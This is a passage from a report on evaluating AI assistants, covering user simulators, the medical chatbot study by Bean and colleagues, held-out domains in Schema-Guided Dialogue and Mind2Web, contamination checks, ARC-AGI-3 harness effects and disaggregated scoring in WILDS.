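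The choice of model to simulate the user also affects the assistant's score. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the assistant on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer models may be better at playing customers, or they may have trained on τ-Bench, which has been public since June 2024. The difference of almost 9 points is nearly as large as the dialect gap. Scores from different simulators aren't comparable, because an assistant's score can rise when only the simulator has changed.

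### The public and a medical chatbot

Shoppers on τ-Bench had written instructions telling them what they wanted, but people with a medical problem often don't know which facts matter. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study, with 1,298 UK adults, of what happens when such people consult a language model.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about a person who falls ill at home, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. The options were self-care, a routine appointment, an urgent appointment, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions a patient should consider. Participants then read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a course of action, and named the conditions behind their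 choice. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses between August and October 2024.

When Bean and colleagues gave the models the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, which used web search instead, chose equally well and named a relevant condition more often, in about 47% of cases according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.

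In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the whole scenario. This 26-point drop most likely occurred because users left out information the models needed. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the user's final answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. The user's first message left out necessary information in 16 of them, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's reply could be. One user seems to have withheld details on purpose to test the chatbot. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told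 to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Even when the model named the right condition, it usually named wrong ones too. It suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were right. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were right, so users were only slightly better at picking from the model's suggestions than someone choosing at random.

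The fall from 95% to under 35% probably overstates the harm, though. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched, so longer lists had a better chance, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of a course of action is the fairer comparison because everybody had to pick exactly one, and there the loss was about 12 points or more.

The study compares models working alone with models used by a person, rather than one group of users with another. It is relevant to unfamiliar users because it measures the gap between how medical models perform in developers' usual tests, which provide a complete description of the case, and how they perform when the public uses them. Someone with less medical vocabulary or less practice with chatbots is more likely to leave out details when describing the case and to miss or misunderstand parts of the answer.

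All three models date from 2024, and more recent evidence is mixed. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a 2026 benchmark of questions about breathing problems, found that GPT-5.5 did best of three models, but every model tested sometimes underestimated how urgently a patient needed care. The benchmark used fixed prompts, so it can't show whether real patients now fare better.

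A study with real patients was more encouraging. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, 98 patients who had booked an urgent appointment first talked to AMIE, a Google system that asks about symptoms and medical history. Clinicians watched the conversations and never had to step in for safety, though they flagged one invented statement and clarified five cases. AMIE asks for the facts that users in the British study failed to volunteer, which may explain much of the difference. But the clinicians judged AMIE's own output, and a doctor saw every patient afterwards, whereas the British participants had to decide for themselves.

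### What simulated patients missed

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in the patient's place. They told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use plain words, keep messages short and invent no symptoms. They ran each scenario ten times with each model, for 300 conversations in all.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, well above the human results. They also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 pairings of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did, whereas real people given the same scenario and model made different choices.

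The simulation was also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing a course of action, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores were unrelated. Scores on questions about the same illnesses from MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams, were no better a guide. A model could score above 80% on a topic where its human users scored below 20%.

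GPT-4o played the patient with the whole scenario in its prompt, and it was good at picking out the details that mattered. An evaluator will therefore learn little from this simulation about how well a chatbot serves people who can't pick out those details.

### How researchers score simulators

These failures have led researchers to test simulators before trusting them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* proposes a score out of 100, the User-Sim Index, and applies it to 31 models that simulate users. The index averages six parts. Four cover behaviour: style, how much information the user gives at a time, how the user expresses or resolves uncertainty, and how the user reacts when things go wrong. The other two are 100 minus the calibration error, and how closely the simulator's ratings of the assistant match people's.

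For each habit, the behavioural parts compare the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

similarity = 100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 29.0% of people's messages were short, but only 1.0% of GPT-4o's were, which gives a similarity of 100 × 2/30, or 6.7. People were polite in 15.3% of messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, for a similarity of 47.6.

When one batch of people was compared with another, it scored 92.7 on the index. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, except within OpenAI's GPT series.

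An average of six parts can hide the information an evaluator needs most. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for style, one of the lowest results, yet it had the lowest calibration error of the simulators in the main results. It might be the best choice for estimating the success rate of today's assistant. But its estimate could be accurate only because its errors cancel out, and they might not cancel out for the next assistant.

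In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores can be used to identify a bad simulator. They started from real sessions in which people had worked with an AI agent on things like web apps, games and designs. From each session they wrote a profile of the user's goal, requirements and manner, and had a simulator play that user with a new agent. They then sabotaged the simulator in one of ten ways and ran the session again. Some simulators pursued a different goal or forgot requirements. Others stopped early, favoured one agent over the rest, or had instructions to approve broken work. A useful measure should give the sabotaged version a lower score.

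Three existing sets of measures, from SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together, detected six, five and six of the ten kinds of sabotage, respectively. None detected favouritism, even though it changed the agents' ranking. The measures did worst on simulators that approved broken work. Even VISTA's best measure scored a group of these above a group of normal ones about 99 times in 100.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose replacement measures at three levels. The broadest asks whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as real users do. A language model labels each of the user's reactions, and every agent gets a score:

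satisfaction = (acceptances + stops − corrections − rejections) / all labelled reactions and stops

The next level compares simulated users as a group with real users, for example in how often they report a bug or complain after an error. The most detailed level checks whether each simulated user kept to the original person's goal, requirements and style.

These measures caught all ten kinds of sabotage, but the test was lenient because a set of measures passed if any one of them fell reliably. The same team also designed both the sabotage and the measures. The measures are weak at filtering single conversations. At a threshold that let through 5% of replays with the wrong goal, requirements, style, language or role, the best measure kept only 10% of normal replays. Simulated users that stopped early even looked more human on some of the group measures, because the normal simulator talks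 for longer than people do.

As written, the satisfaction formula counts every stop in the agent's favour, so a customer who gives up in frustration adds as much to the score as one who leaves happy. If newcomers give up more often than regulars, the formula will understate the gap in satisfaction between them.

The team applied the measures to six simulators on 351 real sessions, and no simulator led at all three levels. SimulatorArena's simulator came closest to real users' ranking of nine agents, putting about 30 of the 36 pairs in the same order as the users did. A simulator built on Claude Sonnet 5 matched about 26 pairs, although it behaved more like real users in other respects.

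The transcripts show problems that a high score can miss. One simulated user asked for a logo and a banner, and called the result "perfect" both when an agent delivered the image files and when another supplied only text prompts for making them elsewhere. In a different session, the real user had complained that an app was "just like not updating", but the simulated user named the faulty line of code and explained how to fix it. That makes the agent's job much easier than it would be with a customer who can't program, and the evaluator may want to measure the experience of just such customers.

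The 351 sessions came from 348 people using 23 languages, but the headline scores average over all of them. A simulator could do well on that average and badly for speakers of one language.

### Attempts to make simulators more realistic

The easiest remedy to try is a better prompt. Seshadri and colleagues told their simulated customers to be polite no more than once or twice in a conversation. Calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers, 6.2 for Indians and 4.2 for Kenyans, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English and 1.0 for Nigerians. They also gave the simulator a nationality, with prompts such as "Your name is Ramesh and you are from Mumbai, India." The error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya, and hardly changed for Nigeria.

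These changes don't support strong conclusions. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks into levels again after each new prompt, and the politeness instruction moved 11 of the 18 to a different level. Some would probably have moved if the simulation had been rerun with the original prompt. The Indian result is especially odd because the calibration error fell even though the simulated success rate rose from 50% to 55.6% with the new prompt, further from the real rate of 46.2%.

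*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* tests a prompt for GPT-5-mini, based on the paper's findings, on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more human, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. The paper describes this as a small first attempt, so the result doesn't rule out a better prompt.

Training models to imitate users hasn't solved the problem either. The four such models in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* scored between 46.9 and 67.2. Assistants succeeded less often with these simulators than with real people, but this isn't evidence of realism, because the paper attributes it to the simulators' limited ability to follow complicated instructions. One simulator sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent. MIMESIS-9B, a newer trained simulator, came last of the six that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared, although it received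 less information about each user than some of the others.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues list other work from 2026 that addresses narrower faults. One project controls when a simulated user reveals each piece of information. Another, CUE, checks whether simulated users succeed and fail in the same places as real ones, a test close to what a degradation study needs.

Whatever the method, the evaluator should improve the simulator on one set of human conversations and test it on another set with different users and tasks. Otherwise, the simulator may score well only because it has learned to copy the people in the first set.

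### When a simulator is worth using

The objections are serious, but live studies have problems too. Bean and colleagues needed almost eight weeks to collect their responses, and the models were well out of date by the time the results appeared in February 2026. A developer who changes an assistant every few weeks can't wait that long. Simulated users can test each version on the day it is ready and repeat the same tasks without remembering them. They can also describe a medical emergency or act out losing patience with a bank without harming anyone.

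Simulators are good for finding faults, because a fault is real whether a real or simulated user triggers it. If an assistant charges the wrong card when a simulated customer changes her mind, the developer can fix that without knowing how many real customers change their minds. Using simulators to compare versions of an assistant is riskier, because simulated users may reward the wrong behavior. Using them to estimate how much worse the assistant does with a new group is riskier still, because the estimate depends on how accurately the simulator imitates that group.

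The most tempting argument for simulators is that they can cover groups that are hard to recruit. An evaluator can write a prompt for an elderly AAVE speaker in a minute, whereas Seshadri and colleagues managed to recruit only 22 such speakers. But this argument is also the hardest to rely on, because these groups have the fewest human conversations to check the simulator against.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends comparing assistants broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks and reporting whether the conclusions hold. The smaller set should include every domain and both easy and hard cases. When the evaluation concerns unfamiliar users, the people repeating the tasks must come from the groups in question. The paper's participants were mostly English-speaking Americans, so a simulator that matches them may still misrepresent other users.

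## Testing on unseen domains

An assistant that handles a customer's English and habits well can still do worse when the customer asks about a subject, service or website it hasn't dealt with before. Researchers who train their own models can measure this loss by keeping some domains out of the training data. Outsiders can't do that with a commercial model, so they write new questions or invent new environments.

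### How to withhold a domain

The evaluator first writes down a rule for what counts as one domain, such as all requests involving the same service or website. Some domains then stay out of the training data, the worked examples in the prompt, and the practice questions a developer uses to choose between versions. The developer trains on the remaining domains and sets aside some of their requests for the final test, which scores familiar and withheld domains separately.

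If a developer trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one that does best on the withheld domains, its score on those domains will be too high because they helped to choose it. A developer who wants to tune for new domains needs a second group of withheld domains for tuning.

Even a clean split mixes novelty with difficulty, because the withheld domains may simply be harder. The cure is to withhold each domain in turn and compare every domain with itself:

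loss in domain d = score on d after training with d − score on d after training without d

This is the same oracle comparison, with the model trained on every domain as the oracle. It takes 21 training runs for 20 domains, which helps explain why the two best-known tests below each use only a single split.

### New services in Schema-Guided Dialogue

The models in both of those tests are long obsolete, but the designs are still worth knowing. *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents* (Rastogi, Zang and colleagues, 2019) introduced Schema-Guided Dialogue, a collection of conversations in which a customer books flights, finds films or checks a bank balance. Each service comes with a schema, a plain-language list of what it can do and which details it needs. After every customer message, the model has to fill in the details given so far, such as the departure city.

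The collection covers 45 invented services in 20 domains, but the training set has only 26 services in 16 domains. Alarms, messaging, payments and trains never appear in training. Other domains appear in training, but the test uses a different service. For example, one flight service has a field for the number of stops, while another has a field for whether the flight must be direct.

Two programs, playing customer and assistant, produced an outline of each conversation, and crowd workers rewrote it in natural English. The customers therefore behave in much the same way whatever the service, which makes it easier to attribute a drop in performance to the service. The conversations are less realistic, though, because people may well talk to a bank differently from how they talk to a box office.

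Twenty-five teams competed on this data. *Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking Task at DSTC8* (Rastogi, Zang and colleagues, 2020) reports their scores separately for services that were and weren't in the training data. The table shows joint goal accuracy, which counts a turn as right only if every detail is right.

| System | Familiar services (%) | New services (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
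| Organisers' baseline | 41.3 | 20.0 | 21 |
| Team 9 (winner) | 92.4 | 84.6 | 8 |
| Team 10 | 92.0 | 61.9 | 30 |
| Team 2 | 73.6 | 24.1 | 50 |
| Team 16 | 52.9 | 54.5 | −2 |

Team 9 and Team 10 scored about the same on familiar services but were 23 points apart on new ones. Team 2 beat the baseline by 32 points on familiar services but by only 4 on new ones. Of the nine teams that submitted papers, only Team 2 didn't start from a pretrained language model.

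A small gap between scores on familiar and new services is good only if both scores are high. Team 16 scored slightly higher on new services than on familiar ones, but it trailed the winner by 30 points on new services and 40 on familiar ones.

Later work on the same data shows that a model's average accuracy can rise without any improvement on new services. *SGD-QA* (Zhang, Noroozi and colleagues, 2021) compared several models on single-domain practice conversations. Better rules for keeping track of details from earlier turns raised the average accuracy of one model, FastSGT, from 49.0% to 56.1%. All of the gain came from familiar services, where accuracy rose from 71.0% to 88.0%, while accuracy on new services fell slightly, from 32.0% to 31.5%.

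The SGD-QA model instead treats each description in the schema as a question and looks for the answer in the conversation. It beat the baseline by only 2 points on familiar services (73.1% against 71.1%) but by 26 on new ones (58.8% against 32.4%).

### Why the new services were harder

Rastogi and colleagues attributed the baseline's gap mainly to values, such as names, that hadn't appeared in training. This is a narrower problem than failing to understand a new kind of service. A model can recognize that a bus booking needs a destination and still get the name of the town wrong.

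The baseline scored 57.7% on the alarm domain, the second-best result among the 18 domains in the test, although training had included no alarm service. I don't think it had learned to set alarms, because its average accuracy there was only 1.8% on details that had a value. A turn with nothing to fill in counts as right if the model leaves everything blank, so most of the 57.7% probably came from such turns.

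The alarms domain alone changes the conclusion. With each domain weighted equally, the baseline averaged 17% on new services in familiar domains and 23% on the four new domains, so new domains look easier. Without alarms, the average for new domains drops to 12%, and they look harder.

Which domains are harder also depends on the model, so "new service" and "new domain" are not fixed levels of difficulty. The baseline did better on flights (23.9%), a domain it had trained on through another service, than on messaging (10.2%), which was completely new. *Candidate Attended Dialogue State Tracking Using BERT* (2026) describes another system from the challenge's 2020 workshop that scored 32.2% on the flight service in the test and 68.3% on messaging.

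A service can become new to a model just because its description is reworded. The companion test SGD-X rewrites every schema in five versions, each further from the original wording. According to *Zero-Shot Generalizable End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog System using Context Summarization and Domain Schema* (2023), two of the best models did significantly worse on the rewritten schemas. This matters more now because assistants also read descriptions of the tools they can use. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) links the older work to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting assistants to tools. An evaluator can copy the SGD-X method by rewording a tool's description without changing the tool.

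### New tasks, websites and domains in Mind2Web

In *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) drew the boundaries at three levels instead of two. They collected 2,350 tasks, such as finding a flight or booking a service, on 137 real websites and recorded the clicks and typing that completed each one. The websites fall into five domains: travel, shopping, service, entertainment and information.

Mind2Web holds out two of its five domains, service and information, along with some websites from the other three. It also holds out a fifth of the tasks on the remaining websites. Models are therefore tested on new tasks on familiar websites, new websites in familiar domains, and new domains.

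Their best model was a fine-tuned version of Flan-T5 XL, an open Google model. They also tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with three worked examples in the prompt and no further training, though they ran GPT-4 on only 50 tasks at each level. The table gives the percentage of steps on which the model chose both the right part of the page and the right action. For Flan-T5, it also gives the percentage of tasks with every step right.

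| What is new | Tasks | Flan-T5 steps | Flan-T5 whole tasks | GPT-3.5 steps | GPT-4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 252 | 52.0 | 5.2 | 17.4 | 36.2 |
| Website | 177 | 38.9 | 5.1 | 16.2 | 30.1 |
| Domain | 912 | 39.6 | 2.9 | 18.6 | 26.4 |

Flan-T5 lost about 13 points on new websites and no more than that on new domains. Deng and colleagues conclude that the drop comes mostly from the variety of website designs and little from the subject matter.

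The two models without Mind2Web training offer a rough check on difficulty. All the websites were equally new to them as far as this training goes, so if the second and third groups were simply harder, their scores should have fallen too. An evaluator can subtract whatever fall they show:

adjusted gap = (trained model's gap) − (untrained model's gap)

For new websites, with GPT-3.5 as the comparison, this gives (52.0 − 38.9) − (17.4 − 16.2) = 11.9 points, which would mean difficulty explains very little of the loss. But GPT-3.5 is a weak comparison because it got fewer than one step in five right whatever the website. GPT-4's scores fell by 6 and 10 points, which could be due to difficulty or, with so few tasks, to chance. *ScribeAgent* (2024) provides the best evidence. It tested a web agent trained on other data and found similar performance at all three levels. On balance, most of Flan-T5's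 loss seems to come from novelty.

The familiar score may have been too high. *AdaptAgent* (2024) compared tasks by their Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two tasks share divided by the number of distinct words across both. "Book a flight to Boston" and "book a flight to Denver" share four words out of six, for a similarity of 0.67. The paper found highly similar pairs across the training tasks and the test of new tasks, and rebuilt the split by moving the least similar tasks into the test. With the original split, some of the 13 points may reflect near-repeats on familiar websites.

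Task completion can show a very different gap between familiar and new websites than step accuracy does. Flan-T5 completed 5.2% of new tasks on familiar websites and 5.1% on new ones. It failed nearly every task on familiar websites, so its completion rate could barely fall. With strong agents, the gap is larger for whole tasks than for steps. If an agent gets 95% of steps right on familiar sites and 90% on new ones, and a task takes seven independent steps, it completes 70% of tasks on familiar sites and 48% on new ones. The gap is 5 points for steps and 22 points for tasks. Both figures are correct, and an evaluator should report both.

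### Where to draw the boundaries

An "unseen domain" can be anything from one airline's website to the whole of medicine, and the size of the performance gap depends on how much is withheld. If a developer withholds one airline but trains the assistant on three others, the training covers nearly everything the assistant needs for the fourth. Withholding all airlines is a harder test, and withholding all travel is harder still, unless the main obstacle is something other than the unfamiliar domain.

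Mind2Web suggests that the boundaries between domains often don't match what makes a site difficult for an assistant. It groups sites by subject matter, but a library and a hotel can have nearly identical search forms, while two hotels can have very different ones. I would draw at least one set of boundaries by how a site or service works, for example by withholding every site with a certain kind of calendar. Boundaries that follow the difficulty will produce a larger performance gap, from which the developer can tell what to fix.

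Narrow domains also create a practical problem because each has few test items. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a test of current web agents, divides 300 tasks into six categories, and only 16 of the tasks are in analytics. The best result in that category was 68.8%, or 11 tasks, and one more success would have raised it to 75%.

The choice of unseen domain should depend on the decision the test will inform. A company about to add a fifth airline needs to know how the assistant performs on new airlines. A test on a new industry would overstate the drop in performance the company should expect.

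### Which agent tests still withhold domains

Researchers still use these designs when they train their own agents. *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026) uses Mind2Web's three levels to test a memory system.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) withholds whole benchmarks from training. It trains a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on six web applications from the WebArena benchmark. The familiar test has 381 new tasks on the same applications, written by different people. The paper treats four other benchmarks as fully out-of-distribution, including one on ServiceNow, a business platform unlike anything in the training environments. That label seems too strong for another of the four, VisualWebArena, which extends WebArena to tasks that require looking at images.

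*Weasel* (2026) also trains small models on one collection of web tasks and scores them on other benchmarks. This works well for comparing training methods, but calculating a degradation gap also requires a score on new tasks from the training collection.

No such split exists for the strongest agents, because outsiders can't keep a website out of their training data. WebArena-Pro reports results by domain instead. Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 tied for the best overall score, 62.3%. Codex completed 81.8% of the communication tasks and, calculating from its overall score, about 59% of the rest. But all five coding agents did best on communication, whichever company's model they used. The most likely explanation is that those tasks are easier, and without a withheld split or a human baseline, we can't say how much novelty adds to the difficulty of the others.

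### Borrowing a second dataset

Before web agents, researchers usually tested models on a new domain by training them on one public dataset and testing them on another with the same task. For example, a model might learn to judge sentiment from film reviews and then be tested on restaurant reviews. GLUE-X (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) did this for eight language tasks and 21 models up to GPT-3.5, using 13 datasets for the out-of-distribution tests. Accuracy fell significantly in every setting.

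Yuan and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023) that many such tests were too easy. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks and 20 datasets, with test data chosen to be challenging and clearly different from the training data. Training methods designed for robustness did little better than ordinary fine-tuning. With plenty of training data, small fine-tuned models beat large language models on familiar data, but large models given examples in the prompt did better on new data.

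Both findings are from a period when models learned a task from one dataset. The size of the BOSS gaps is also a poor guide to the average new domain, because the benchmark's shifts were chosen to be hard. Calderon and colleagues' warning about harder domains applies to both benchmarks.

### Familiar articles that have changed

A domain can also become less familiar gradually, as its texts change. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) tested this with Wikipedia, whose revision history preserves every edit.

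One study started with six reading tests built on Wikipedia passages and collected earlier or later versions of each passage that still contained the answer. For eight small open models with public training data, including OLMo 2 and TinyLlama, it measured how similar each version was to the same article's text in the model's training data. It then removed questions that a model could answer without the passage, sorted the rest into ten groups by similarity, and calculated accuracy in each group.

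Accuracy generally fell as similarity fell. On BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 got 71.1% right in the most similar group and 12.5% in one of the least similar. Across all models and tests, accuracy fell by an average of 6.6 points for every 0.1 drop in similarity, though this varied a lot. The average fall was 8.4 points on SQuAD 2.0, where the answer is usually a phrase in the passage, and 2.4 points on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages.

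OLMo 2's score of 12.5% on yes/no questions is well below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because of how the questions were filtered. The only questions left were ones the model had got wrong without the passage, so a model that ignored the passage and repeated its first answer would score close to zero. The low score therefore suggests that OLMo 2 relied on memory instead of the passage when the text was unfamiliar. This is worrying for an assistant that has to answer from a company's current policy. But the fall from 71.1% to 12.5% applies only to questions the model gets wrong from memory, and the fall across all questions would be smaller.

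People answered a sample of questions from each group on four of the tests, and their accuracy didn't consistently fall as similarity fell, so the passages had not simply become unreadable. But the groups contain different questions about different articles, and some could be harder for machines without being harder for people. I would have liked each question to be tested with two versions of its passage, one close to the training text and one far from it, as in the paired tests of dialect. The method also needs public training data, so nobody outside the companies can yet repeat it on a frontier model.

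### New questions for closed models

An evaluator can still test a closed model by comparing its scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, as with GPT-4 and the Codeforces problems. LiveCodeBench (Jain and colleagues, 2024) makes this easier by gathering programming problems from contest websites and recording when each appeared. One of DeepSeek's coding models, released shortly after September 2023, did much worse on LeetCode problems published from that month onwards.

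Scores might also fall because the later problems are harder. To check this, evaluators can test a second model whose training ended before either batch appeared and subtract its drop from the first model's, as with Mind2Web. Suppose the first model scores 70% on old problems and 55% on new ones, while the second scores 40% and 34%. The adjusted drop is 15 − 6 = 9 points. This assumes that extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when one is much stronger, so it helps to use several comparison models. On LiveCodeBench, the scores of several other models held fairly steady over the same months, so harder problems are unlikely to have caused the DeepSeek model's fall.

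The other solution is to rewrite an old test from scratch. Researchers at the data company Scale AI did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, had been public for years. The researchers had people write a new set, GSM1k, without help from language models. They matched it to the original on the number of steps in the solution, the size of the answers and how often people solved the problems.

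Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new set, while the frontier models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old questions word for word tended to lose more, which suggests that contamination was part of the cause.

Matching is only as good as the list of properties being matched. Two problems can have the same number of steps but differ in how confusingly they describe a train journey, which is why the human solve rate is the most valuable item on Scale AI's list. GSM1k also tests only new questions of a very familiar kind. Passing it is evidence that a model didn't merely memorise GSM8K, but not evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar subject.

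### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

Testing a model on an unseen domain requires someone to invent the domain. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a set of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve every game, so a model's failure can't mean that the game is impossible.

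The best frontier model when the benchmark was released, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness. A harness is the software around a model that passes it each new observation, carries out its moves and controls how much of the history it can see. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing that history.

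The second result shows that 37 of those points depended on the software, although the first alone would have suggested that GPT-6 Astra still falls well short on unfamiliar problems. A plausible reason is that a player who loses track of earlier moves has to rediscover the rules. Losing track of moves is a serious weakness in a product, but it isn't an inability to learn new rules, and more training on unusual games would be an expensive way to fix it.

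The right score depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, so it suits comparisons between models. A customer will use an assistant with whatever software its developer supplies, and should care more about the score with that software. The gap between the two scores depends on both the model and the harness. To measure how much each contributes, an evaluator has to run several models with several harnesses, just as separating the effects of dialect and identity takes all four combinations.

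The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% can't be due to the harness, because both scores come from the standard harness. Better general reasoning could explain it, but developers also had six months in which they knew what kind of game to prepare for. The genre may no longer be new to a model even if the test games are, so the next test will need a new genre.

### Knowledge of professional subjects

Most people won't ask an assistant to play an unknown game. They will ask about tax or drug doses, and there a confident false answer does more harm than an admission of ignorance. *AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) tests for both with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Its main score subtracts false answers from correct ones:

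index = 100 · (correct answers − false answers) / all questions

Declining to answer does not lower the index. Suppose an assistant answers 40% of health questions correctly, declines 50% and gets 10% wrong. On law it also answers 40% correctly, but it never declines and gets 60% wrong. Accuracy is the same in both domains, but the index is 30 for health and −20 for law, a gap of 50 points.

Only three of the 2025 frontier models in the study scored above zero, which means the rest gave at least as many false answers as correct ones. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 4.8. Models from three different companies led in the six domains, so a law firm that picks the overall winner may get the wrong model for its work.

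## Reporting error separately for each condition

An overall score doesn't help that law firm, which needs the score for law, or a shop that wants to know how well its assistant serves customers who write in a dialect. Reporting results separately for each subject, product or kind of user is called disaggregated evaluation. According to *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), separate scores take more work because each result may require running the system and grading its answer. They are also harder to summarise, and the scores for unfamiliar users often come from the smallest samples.

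### Reviewers in and out of the training data

WILDS (Koh et al., 2020) set a pattern for reporting error separately for each condition. Its models are now outdated, but its design is still worth copying. In its Amazon dataset, a model reads a product review and predicts the reviewer's rating, from one to five stars. Each reviewer is a separate condition. One test set contains new reviews by people whose other reviews were in the training data, and a second contains reviews by people who were absent from the training data. Both have 75 reviews per reviewer, so every reviewer counts equally.

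WILDS calculates accuracy for each reviewer and reports the 10th percentile, so accuracy is lower than the reported figure for about a tenth of reviewers. The results below are for DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned on reviews by 1,252 people.

| Reviewers in the test | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy at the 10th percentile (%) |
|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 74.7 | 57.3 |
| Absent from the training data | 71.9 | 53.8 |

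The headline gap for this dataset, 18.1 points, is the difference between the average and the 10th percentile among reviewers absent from training (71.9 − 53.8). Performance is 2.8 points lower on average for these reviewers than for reviewers in the training data, and 3.5 points lower at the 10th percentile. Most of the 18.1 points is not due to the reviewers being new, because the same difference among reviewers in the training data is 17.4 points.

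Some of the spread is chance. If the model were equally accurate for everyone, the luck of which 75 reviews were in the test would still put the 10th percentile at 65.4%. It doesn't follow that chance explains 6.5 of the 18.1 points, because independent sources of variation combine through their squares:

observed variance = true variance between users + sampling variance

If reviewers' accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, the observed standard deviation is 18.1 / 1.28 = 14.1 points, of which sampling alone would produce 5.2. Removing the sampling variance leaves a true standard deviation of √(14.1² − 5.2²) = 13.1 points. The true 10th percentile is then about 55%, only about a point above the reported figure.

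Chance affects per-person success rates far more when each person does only a few tasks. If an assistant succeeds half the time with everyone and each person does four tasks, about 31% of people will see it fail at least three times. The 10th percentile of success rates will be 25%, even though the assistant is equally reliable for everyone.

Even if a model really does perform worse for some users, that doesn't prove they are unfamiliar to it. Some people may write reviews that reveal little about their rating. Koh and colleagues found a clearer case in New York police records, where models predicted whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Performance differed widely by race and borough, but training models on the worst-served groups did not reduce the differences. The worst-served racial groups already supplied more than 90% of the data. The likely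 cause was noisier records for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

For another dataset, WILDS reports worst-group accuracy. A model labels online comments as toxic or harmless, and the evaluator groups them by whether they mention any of eight identities, such as Muslim, female or Black, regardless of who wrote them. For each identity, WILDS scores toxic and harmless comments separately, then reports the lowest accuracy. Accuracy was 92.2% overall but only 56.0% in the worst group. A training method that concentrates on the worst group raised that to 70.0%. Neither that method nor two others improved the 10th percentile for Amazon reviewers, whether or not those reviewers were in the training data.

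Later work changed the data and the training methods more than the scoring. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) added almost 3.5 million Amazon reviews without star ratings, so that a model could learn from the writing of more people, and kept the 10th percentile as the score. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) tested a new training method on an earlier, larger version of the data. The method had lower average accuracy than ordinary training but the same 10th percentile, so the gap between the two measures shrank without any benefit to the reviewers with the lowest accuracy.

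Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, examined whether a model's stated confidence is accurate in every domain. Suppose a classifier gives some patients a 90% chance of being ill, and 85% of them are ill in one hospital but 95% in another. The estimate is right on average but too high in the first hospital and too low in the second, which suggests that the classifier relies on signs whose meaning changes between hospitals. On four WILDS datasets, models that were well calibrated across several domains did significantly better on unseen ones. This evidence comes from classifiers, not assistants, but if an assistant states its confidence, an evaluator can easily check its calibration in each condition.

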